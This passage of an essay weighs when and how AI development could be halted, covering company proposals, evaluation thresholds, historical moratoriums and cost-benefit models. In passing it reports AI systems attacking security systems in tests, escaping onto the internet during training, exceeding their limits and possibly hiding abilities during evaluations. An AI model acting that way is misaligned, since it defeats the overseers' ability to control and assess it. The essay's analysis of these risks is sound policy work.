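Anthropic had already offered in June to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would refuse. But the offer is useful, because if every company made it and could check on the others, they could all stop at once without any of them falling behind. Without those checks, each company would wait for the others to stop.

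The law may also hinder a joint slowdown, because competitors who agree to one could look like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Anthropic seems to have had this concern in mind when it asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together.

A government could solve that problem by requiring the slowdown, but the US president has refused to. In late September 2026, CBS News quoted Donald Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later, he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the Associated Press and Forbes described it, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures could help a company notice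 danger, but they don't require anyone to stop, and the accord is voluntary.

After a summit that same month, the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue about advanced AI. These measures are far from a joint halt, but they could make one easier, because learning of a serious incident abroad gives a government a new reason to stop.

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for federal law. They include mandatory testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a power to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing, so the president's refusal may not settle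 the matter.

One of the principles would directly add chances to halt. Amodei wants a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. He would like the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a regulator extend the wait. Governments in the earlier example needed two months to react to a warning, so this would be just long enough. A 14-day wait would be far too short for a government, though it might be enough for a company. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

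OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. It would limit how much more capable than people superintelligence may become, and loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI's reason is close to the claim that a safe result doesn't remove the danger. "Even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI," the company wrote, it may be "beyond our control", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. It didn't say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

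The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that good examples and voluntary standards are enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he grants that Anthropic's habits spread to other companies, partly because job candidates tell rivals why they chose Anthropic. But he considers the example itself "woefully inadequate", and he thinks that a company that races towards superintelligence to set a good example also encourages everyone else to race.

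### Slowing down with China behind

Amodei's main argument against a full halt is that authoritarian states might get ahead. How serious this risk is depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and benefit from leaked ideas.

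If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting computing power or the use of AI in AI research would use up much of the American lead but probably not all of it. The United States could therefore regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

That makes a moderate slowdown look more feasible than many people assume. It helps less with a complete halt. If American development stopped, Chinese developers would run out of new ideas to copy, but they could still catch up to where the Americans had stopped, perhaps within a year, and then go further.

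### Whether anyone would see the threshold coming

Both companies want rules that apply when a model reaches a certain level of capability. For these rules to work, someone has to be able to measure that level before a model passes it, which has become harder.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

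METR's test therefore stopped working when its results mattered most. Anthropic estimated in June that the time horizon was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours (two working days) to 160 hours (roughly a working month) in about 13 months. METR's current tasks couldn't reliably measure any of that growth.

ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, consists of unfamiliar puzzle-like environments that people can solve without instructions. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, the best AI score rose from 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026 to 30% on 24 July and 62.7% on 3 September, when OpenAI's Astra took it. If a law had set a limit at 50%, a government that saw the July score would have had about six weeks to act before Astra passed the limit.

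Even that comparison depends on how people run the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, which is the same for every company's models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the gain since July. A rule based on the standard harness would have missed much of what Astra could do with better tools.

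OpenAI suggests setting its limits with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and which OpenAI calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare.

None of these numbers measures the threshold itself, which depends on a system's abilities, whether it would resist, and how well people have prepared. Tests of a model's behaviour can also miss serious problems. After the summer incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

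Developers can sometimes spot a specific danger and reduce it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI recognised that the model might reach its Critical level, and had time to add safeguards. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, an older model tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, whereas Astra never did. But a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next. Only weeks later, a different model got onto the internet during training, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits.

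### Two moratoriums in biology

Biologists have at least twice halted dangerous research for longer than any AI pause has lasted. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could be dangerous. Researchers broadly complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments with greater possible danger. The meeting still ruled out the riskiest experiments for the time being.

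No disaster had prompted this halt. It shows that experts can stop in response to an uncertain danger, and that a halt can lead to carefully considered rules. But it covered only a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, and the work offered little profit at the time. The scientists also depended mostly on public funding and each other's good opinion, which made it risky to ignore the request.

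The second halt came in October 2014. After several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked other researchers to stop voluntarily. The pause stopped 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such research.

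This pause lasted more than three years because the government funded the work and could stop paying for it. It has no such control over AI companies, which can raise money from investors. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. To halt AI, a government would have to use the law or restrict access to chips. The funding pause also covered only one country's money, and its many exemptions show how quickly a halt can shrink once officials consider individual projects.

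### Estimating q from a handful of cases

Three alarms in 2026 were serious enough for a developer to stop some of its work: OpenAI's in July, Anthropic's that summer and OpenAI's in September. Even if q were only 37%, there would be about a one in 20 chance of three halts in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so these halts don't show that q is close to 100%.

None of those three alarms led to a worldwide halt, which might suggest that q is zero for a worldwide halt. But even if q were 63%, there would be a one in 20 chance of three refusals in a row. If there are five more chances and they are independent, the probability of a worldwide halt is zero if q is zero, and more than 99% if q is 63%.

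One can reasonably guess that q is quite low for a worldwide halt, but mostly for other reasons. The US president opposes a halt, and so does the head of a company that has campaigned for a slowdown. China would also have to agree.

The cases tell us even less if they are connected. They all happened within about three months, two of them at the same company, and the first made everyone more alert. If the correlation between any two cases is 0.5, the three together provide only as much information as

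3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5

independent cases.

Counting only the alarms that led to a pause also makes q look too high. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most incidents may have been minor, and many were probably discovered at the same time. But if ten were serious enough to justify a pause, and OpenAI paused twice, q would be 20%. Nobody outside the company can say how many were that serious.

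The record provides slightly better evidence about whether a developer that stops once will stop again. In the earlier example, people in half of all possible worlds would never halt. A single halt rules those worlds out, so the probability that people use the next chance rises from 20% to 40%. OpenAI stopped in August and again in September, which is consistent with being willing to make short pauses, but it might still never accept a long one.

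So far, companies have coordinated their public statements better than their actions. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer, but each was responding to its own incidents, and Anthropic did not disclose its pause until it was over. In September, Anthropic launched a model while OpenAI's training was on hold. In November, OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay by proposing shared limits. It complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. As long as that is true, one company's pause gives the others little reason to join it.

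## How to weigh a chance to halt, and whether to use it early or late

A company or government that can halt has to decide whether more time is worth having. A simple stopping rule is to wait another year as long as the reduction in risk outweighs what is lost by waiting. The rule assumes that people will build superintelligence eventually. Under this rule, how fast the risk falls matters more than how large it is, because waiting achieves nothing if the risk never falls.

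In the earlier example, a launch carries a 10% risk today, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. If each year of waiting carries a 0.2% risk from other threats to humanity, people should wait about 15 years, until the launch risk is about 2%. If each year of waiting instead means a 1% loss, roughly the share of living people who die each year, people should launch at once, because the first year of safety work would only offset that loss and later years would remove less risk.

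Both cases involve the same technology and the same forecast of safety progress. Much of the dispute about waiting is therefore about which harms count against it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, considers two possible harms in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). About 0.75% of living people die each year, and he puts existential risks other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year.

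| What a year of waiting costs | Size of the cost | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other existential risks (Carlsmith) | 0.1% | 1% | 22 years |
| Other existential risks (earlier examples) | 0.2% | 2% | 15 years |
| Deaths of living people (Carlsmith) | 0.75% | 7.5% | 3 years |
| Deaths of living people, rounded up | 1% | 10% | None |
| Deaths of living people (Bostrom's models) | 2.5% | 25% | None |

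The rows about deaths leave out future generations. For someone who cares about them, a year's deaths are tiny compared with extinction, and the other existential risks make up most of the harm.

Those risks count fully against waiting only if a safe superintelligence would end them. Carlsmith wouldn't be surprised if the years after a safe launch were still dangerous. If the launch only halved the other risks in the second row, each year of waiting would add a 0.1% risk, and people should wait 22 years instead of 15. On the other hand, AI could make biological weapons easier to build during the wait, which would make waiting more dangerous.

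Carlsmith thinks an ideal halt would be worthwhile for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. But he criticises people who would lift a halt only after a formal proof of safety or near-total consensus. Suppose people waited until the 10% risk had fallen to 0.01%, which would take about 66 years. If the risk of something else destroying humanity were 0.2% a year, it would add up to 12% over that time, more than the 10% risk of launching on the first day.

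The rule can end a wait too soon because it looks only one year ahead. Suppose each year of delay does as much harm as one percentage point of risk, and researchers need two years to build new tools before the risk drops from 10% to 4% in the third. Under the rule, people should launch immediately, since waiting one year wouldn't reduce the risk. But waiting all three years would reduce the risk by six points, while the delay would do only three points of harm. *'The AI Dilemma'*, which extends a model of growth and existential risk by the economist Chad Jones, had a similar mistake. Its code searched for the best pause only locally, and the corrected version found that pausing was best in some cases.

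### Actors who would launch sooner

The simple 2021 model that Bostrom cites gives a more exact version of the rule. People succeed only if they survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself. If other dangers destroy them at a rate of m per year and safety work reduces the launch risk at a rate of k, their chance of success is highest if they launch when the risk reaches

m / (m + k).

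If m is 0.1% and k is 10%, the threshold is about 1%. If m is 1% instead, the threshold is 9.1%, so a project that starts at 10% should wait about a year before launching, though waiting hardly changes its chance of success.

m depends on whose survival matters. A government could fall in a war that humanity survived, so a government that cares mainly about itself has a higher m than humanity does. If its m is 1% and humanity's is 0.1%, it will accept about nine times as much risk of human extinction as would be best for humanity, even if it is rational and judges the danger correctly.

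Safety research can then backfire. Suppose the risk is 12% and a new technique cuts it to 6%. The government launches immediately because 6% is below its threshold, although humanity would do better to wait. Economists call this "risk compensation". *Notes on risk compensation* analyzes it for an AI lab but leaves open whether the effect would be large or small.

Without the technique, however, the government would have waited just under three years and then launched at a risk of 9.1%. The technique therefore does harm only if something better would have happened in those years, such as an agreement to halt.

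### Halting now

*AI pause*, an essay from mid-2026, argues for halting as soon as possible, mainly because nobody can stop AI the moment they decide to. A halt takes time to work, and AI keeps getting more dangerous in the meantime. If people wait until they are confident that existing models are dangerous, they will start far too late.

According to one commenter, supporters of a worldwide pause would have to win over policymakers and the public, write detailed proposals and start negotiations, and the first round would probably fail. Even after an agreement, governments might set the pause to start two years later.

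Another commenter thought a basic halt could come much faster. The US government had just imposed controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, so it might also be able to order the big American labs to stop, then work out the details later. A third replied that stopping public use of a model without stopping further development is in many ways worse than useless. The controls suggest that one government can act quickly, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly several rival governments could stop development together.

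*We're not ready* argues that adequate protection would need major advances in information security and alignment, and that even decades might not be enough to make them. It favours a global halt now on developing more capable AI and building more hardware for it, but expresses less certainty about a partial halt. If preparation does take decades, starting early matters much more than having a few extra months with better AI systems.

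### Halting late

The main reason to halt late is that people would then have better AI to study and to help with the research. Bostrom gives this reason for a late pause. Some also think that people's willingness to pause is limited, and that they shouldn't use it up before a pause is most useful.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that an early halt would also freeze development when safety efforts achieve relatively little, and stop people from learning when the critical period of danger will come. He prefers adjustable brakes that people could apply harder as that period approaches.

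Suppose people will only ever accept one halt, and a late one would do ten times as much good as an early one. Let h be the probability that AI crosses the threshold before the late chance arrives, and q the probability that people use that chance if it does arrive. Waiting for it is then better if

(1 − h) × q × 10 > 1.

If h is 20%, planning for a late halt does more good on average than halting now only if q is above 12.5%. It does 1.6 times as much good if q is 20%, but only 0.8 times as much if q is 10%. So even a large advantage in research doesn't settle whether to halt now or plan for a late halt.

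The advantage might also be smaller than ten. AI learns fastest where feedback is quick and reliable, as in mathematics and programming, so it might speed up the development of more capable AI much more than philosophy or long-term strategy, where it is hard to tell a good answer from a persuasive one. In the worst case, the systems helping people during the halt would be very good at convincing them of bad ideas.

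An early halt makes more sense if AI becomes dangerous before it can speed up research much, or if humans have to do most of the safety research themselves. It makes less sense if everyone will find it easy to stop indefinitely once the danger is obvious. The evidence from 2026 counts somewhat against danger coming first, because AI was already speeding up research considerably, while the known break-ins by AI agents hurt companies but came nowhere near destroying humanity. But an AI that could double the speed of alignment research might need abilities that current models lack, and the record of current models is little guide to how dangerous such an AI would be.

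### Halting on a preset trigger

A conditional pause is a compromise between halting early and halting late. Regulators decide in advance which test results would be alarming, and development stops if a model produces them. For example, a developer might have to stop if its model could do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself to other computers, with 80% reliability. The developer could continue only after showing that it had dealt with the danger.

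A conditional pause should be easier to agree on than an immediate halt. Nobody has to give up anything they are already doing, and many people who doubt that AI is dangerous would agree not to build a system that clearly is. Researchers also get more time with capable models. But the pause is harder to explain than a simple ban, and companies may find ways to pass the safety test without removing the danger.

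The trigger also has to go off early enough to arrange a halt before AI reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a time horizon of 160 hours, or about a month of skilled work. If horizons double every four months and a halt takes a year to arrange, the horizon will grow eightfold in that time, so the trigger has to be set at 20 hours. If better tools can double the horizon that tests measure, it has to be set at ten.

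METR put an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so under these made-up assumptions a conditional pause would already be due. Someone who prefers a late trigger should want governments to be able to act quickly. If governments could halt within two months, the trigger could be set at about 57 hours, even allowing for the better tools.

A dangerous system might also hide its abilities during a test or escape before anyone reacted. A safety margin helps with hidden abilities only if the system underperforms by less than the margin. A halt on large training runs doesn't stop people from getting more capability out of existing models, so regulators would have to keep testing those models and tighten the limits if necessary.

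Carlsmith favours rules that would require developers to meet a standard before each new level of capability. Regulators could adjust the standard if, for instance, a secret project was catching up. He thinks it's a mistake to imagine one big pause in which researchers solve alignment, after which the race resumes.

### Objections to pausing at all

Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause could make a catastrophe more likely. Her first reason is that alignment research depends on trial and error. A pause in 2023 would have restricted researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well. She points out that before GPT-3, researchers had no general system to experiment on, and she thinks their theoretical work achieved very little.

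This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers have far more capable models to study, and the incidents of 2026 showed serious misbehaviour that nobody had fixed. They would now have useful work to do during a pause, although they still couldn't test their ideas on the next generation of models.

Belrose also worries that a pause would end in a sudden leap, because computing power would build up during it. She notes that the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years.

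Better algorithms could matter even more than better hardware. According to an estimate Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. In a two-year pause, hardware would improve by a factor of 1.7. If research on algorithms continued at its usual speed, it would add a factor of eight, giving developers about 14 times as much effective computing power when the pause ended.

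That could take away later chances to halt. In the earlier example, having one chance instead of six cut the probability of a halt from 74% to 20%. One solution is to limit research on hardware and algorithms as well, and another is to lift the pause in stages. Belrose doubts that governments would manage a careful phase-out, and says that even with one, progress would be faster than if nobody had paused. That's a good reason to decide before a pause begins how it will end, but it doesn't show that the jump would outweigh two years of safety work.

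Her third reason is that research would move underground or to countries with weaker rules. She expects governments outside the pause to attract the least cautious researchers. This problem is most serious if only one country pauses and least serious if every leading developer does, which she thinks is very unlikely.

She would oppose even a worldwide pause, because she thinks enforcing it could lead to permanent global tyranny. She cites Matthew Barnett, who has written that a pause could become indefinite. Temporary halts have led to indefinite ones before. In 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. A 1958 moratorium on atmospheric nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty ban with no end date.

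AI might be especially prone to this. If people fear that a system is hiding its intentions, ordinary tests may never reassure them. Computing power also accumulates during a pause, so lifting the pause becomes more frightening each year. As training gets cheaper, the authorities have to watch more and more people to enforce the ban, and they might eventually need a worldwide police state to do it.

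Stopping progress in hardware and algorithms would keep dangerous training expensive for longer. But some of that research is easy to hide, so the objection to a very long halt is strong. It applies much less to a halt of a few years while training still needs huge data centres.

How much the objection matters also depends on the risk from AI. If misalignment has a 1.5% chance of destroying humanity and an enforced worldwide pause has a 35% chance of ending in tyranny, the pause is a terrible idea, even if tyranny is only half as bad as extinction. If the chance of extinction is instead 30% and the chance of tyranny 5%, the pause could easily be a good idea.

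### Whether one pause makes the next more likely

People don't necessarily have to choose between an early halt and a late one. Suppose an early halt is worth 1 after subtracting its costs, and a late one is worth 10. If the early halt changes the probability of a late one from q to q′, it is worthwhile as long as

1 > 10(q − q′).

Trying to halt early is therefore worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of a late halt by more than ten percentage points. If it raises that chance, the two don't conflict.

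*AI pause* argues that an early halt would make a later one easier. Many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and a successful one would show that it can be done. Governments could also reuse the systems they had built to carry it out, and the most important halt would no longer be the first one anybody had tried.

A commenter wasn't convinced, and pointed to COVID-19. Governments learned a lot from the pandemic, but measures such as lockdowns also created organised opposition, so people may be less willing to accept them next time. Others replied that an AI pause would barely affect most people's daily lives, and that people would react differently to a much deadlier virus.

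Another commenter put the odds that an early pause would help at about 50-50, because it could also backfire. Those odds don't favour holding back. If an early halt is equally likely to raise or lower the probability of a late one by 20 percentage points, the average change is zero, and the early halt still has its own value of 1.

What people do during a halt probably matters a lot. A pause soon after GPT-4 might have produced few concrete results, whereas one in 2026 could start with work on known security failures. OpenAI paused twice that year, but the second pause followed a new incident, so it's hard to tell whether the first pause made the second easier.

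### Restraint between rivals

Carlsmith's essay is mainly about whether people can achieve restraint and what could go wrong. He assumes that in some realistic scenarios, people will lose control of AI unless they slow down. He thinks opponents of restraint who accept this are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by one developer from restraint by several. A developer with a lead can use that time to work on safety, or it can drop out of the race. It needs nobody's permission to do either, but a short lead gives it little time, and the remaining developers still pose a danger. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could regulate the companies in its own country, much as it regulates aircraft and nuclear power. He thinks restraint between countries is much harder.

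Carlsmith thinks that problem, often described as a prisoner's dilemma, could be more like a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if only your country rushes, 60% if only its rival does, and 10% if neither does.

Suppose your country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an equal chance of getting there first. Your country's average results are then:

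| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Your country holds back** | 63 | 16 |
| **Your country rushes** | 50 | 33 |

Your country does better to match its rival, whether that means holding back or rushing. It should hold back if it is more than 57% confident that the rival will too. Inspections could provide this confidence, and leaders could destroy it by saying that the rival is certain to cheat.

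But this works only if both sides take the danger seriously. If your country thinks the risk of rushing alone is below 37%, it will prefer to rush even when its rival holds back. Carlsmith acknowledges that some actors may not believe in the danger at all.

More competitors could make things worse. In the economic model from *The AGI race and existential risk*, firms can expect to gain from building AGI if few enough compete. Above a critical number, they race even though they expect to lose by building it.

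Research on algorithms is the hardest part of an agreement to check, because it doesn't need large, conspicuous factories. If the leaders paused and algorithms kept improving at their recent speed, a secret project with 10% of the leaders' computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half years. The pause would probably slow this progress, but AI that does research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably enforce a halt for a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

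Restarting development would be difficult too. Within a country, companies could give a regulator confidential evidence that their next system is safe. But the United States wouldn't want to show its best algorithms to an international body with Chinese inspectors, and China would worry about American inspectors. Leaks could help secret projects if the two countries shared everything, but nobody could safely approve the next step if they refused.

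How long a halt needs to be also depends on what people want to do with the time. Carlsmith would mostly use it for alignment research by AI systems, which is much faster than research by humans alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather develop smarter humans first, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade. Emulating human brains on computers might eventually be quicker, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

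Of the ways restraint could do harm, Carlsmith worries most that it will concentrate power. A worldwide halt might lead to a single international project, or to one country strong enough to force all the others to stop. Restraint could also make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He still thinks restraint deserves serious effort, but he doesn't think people should give up technical work on alignment to campaign for it.

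A small increase in the danger from concentrated power can cancel the benefit of a halt. Suppose misalignment has a 10% chance of destroying everything, and A, the expected loss if the system is aligned, is 0.30. The total danger is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37. A year of safety work that cuts the misalignment risk to 9% lowers the total to 0.363. But if the method of enforcing the halt raises A to 0.31, the total is 0.372, slightly higher than the original 0.37.

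The same arithmetic can support a halt. If people also used the year to prepare for coups, unemployment and the treatment of digital minds, and this reduced A by a tenth to 0.27, the danger would fall to 0.336. That reduction is almost five times the one from alignment work alone. So people who fear an aligned superintelligence have more reason than others to want extra time and to care who enforces the halt.

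### Preparing to halt without halting

Governments could build MIRI's off switch while development continued, which would give them more chances to halt without using one yet. Most of the drawbacks of halting would come only if they used it. This should appeal to people who disagree about timing, because supporters of an early halt would get the machinery they need and supporters of a late one could wait longer before deciding.

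Hardware is the best place to start. A few companies, including the Dutch manufacturer ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. The chips are specialised, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of power. Besides inspections, Carlsmith mentions technical controls that would let chips report their location, connect only to approved machines or limit how fast they run.

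The switch also needs something to deter cheating. A country could expel the inspectors and resume training, so the others might have to threaten cyberattacks or military strikes. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres where they would be easy to attack. That could make the promise to stop more believable, but it would also make the data centres military targets in every crisis over AI.

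The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI goes further, because it would halt dangerous development once it came into force. Carlsmith describes it as aimed purely at stopping further progress, with the United States and China cooperating to get other countries to join. Even an unsigned draft can help create a chance to halt, because if a serious accident suddenly makes governments willing to act, they can negotiate from an existing text.

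Suppose there is a 30% chance that humanity will need a halt to avoid extinction, and the off switch raises the chance that the halt succeeds from 20% to 60%. That lowers the risk of extinction by 12 percentage points. If someone might abuse the switch to establish a tyranny half as bad as extinction, the switch is still worth building as long as the chance of that is below 24%. Building the switch looks much less worthwhile if a halt is unlikely to be necessary, or if governments would never dare to use it.

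Who controls the switch therefore matters as much as whether it works. Several independent bodies could share the powers to inspect and to order a halt, and each power could expire unless governments renewed it. These safeguards make abuse harder, but they could also slow a halt, because each additional body that has to agree could refuse.

### Questions to ask about a particular chance

Someone deciding whether to use a chance to halt should first ask whether it could be the last. A developer planning an unusually large training run has more reason to worry about this than one planning a small improvement. Having other chances later isn't enough reason to wait. If the same people will be in charge then, under the same pressure to go ahead, they will probably find the same reasons not to stop.

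They should also ask what they expect to learn by waiting, and write down in advance which result would make them halt. If they can't think of one, waiting for more evidence has no option value, and they are deciding to continue. If there is such a result, they need to know whether it will arrive before the threshold and leave them enough time to act on it.

Whether to halt also depends on who else would have to stop. If a company's rivals are three months behind, it can halt for three months before they catch up. A longer halt makes sense only if the rivals also stop, if they would be at least as careful, or if the company's own system is so dangerous that being overtaken is better than going on. For a worldwide halt, the decision-maker has to know whether one government's refusal would ruin the halt or only shorten it.

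Finally, they should ask whether they could undo the decision. Launching a superintelligence may be irreversible, which favours halting when the two choices otherwise look about equal. But some halts are also hard to reverse. A company can quickly end a six-week delay, but it can't always regain its lead. A world authority with the power to bomb data centres might never give that power up, so governments should agree on how to dissolve it before they create it.
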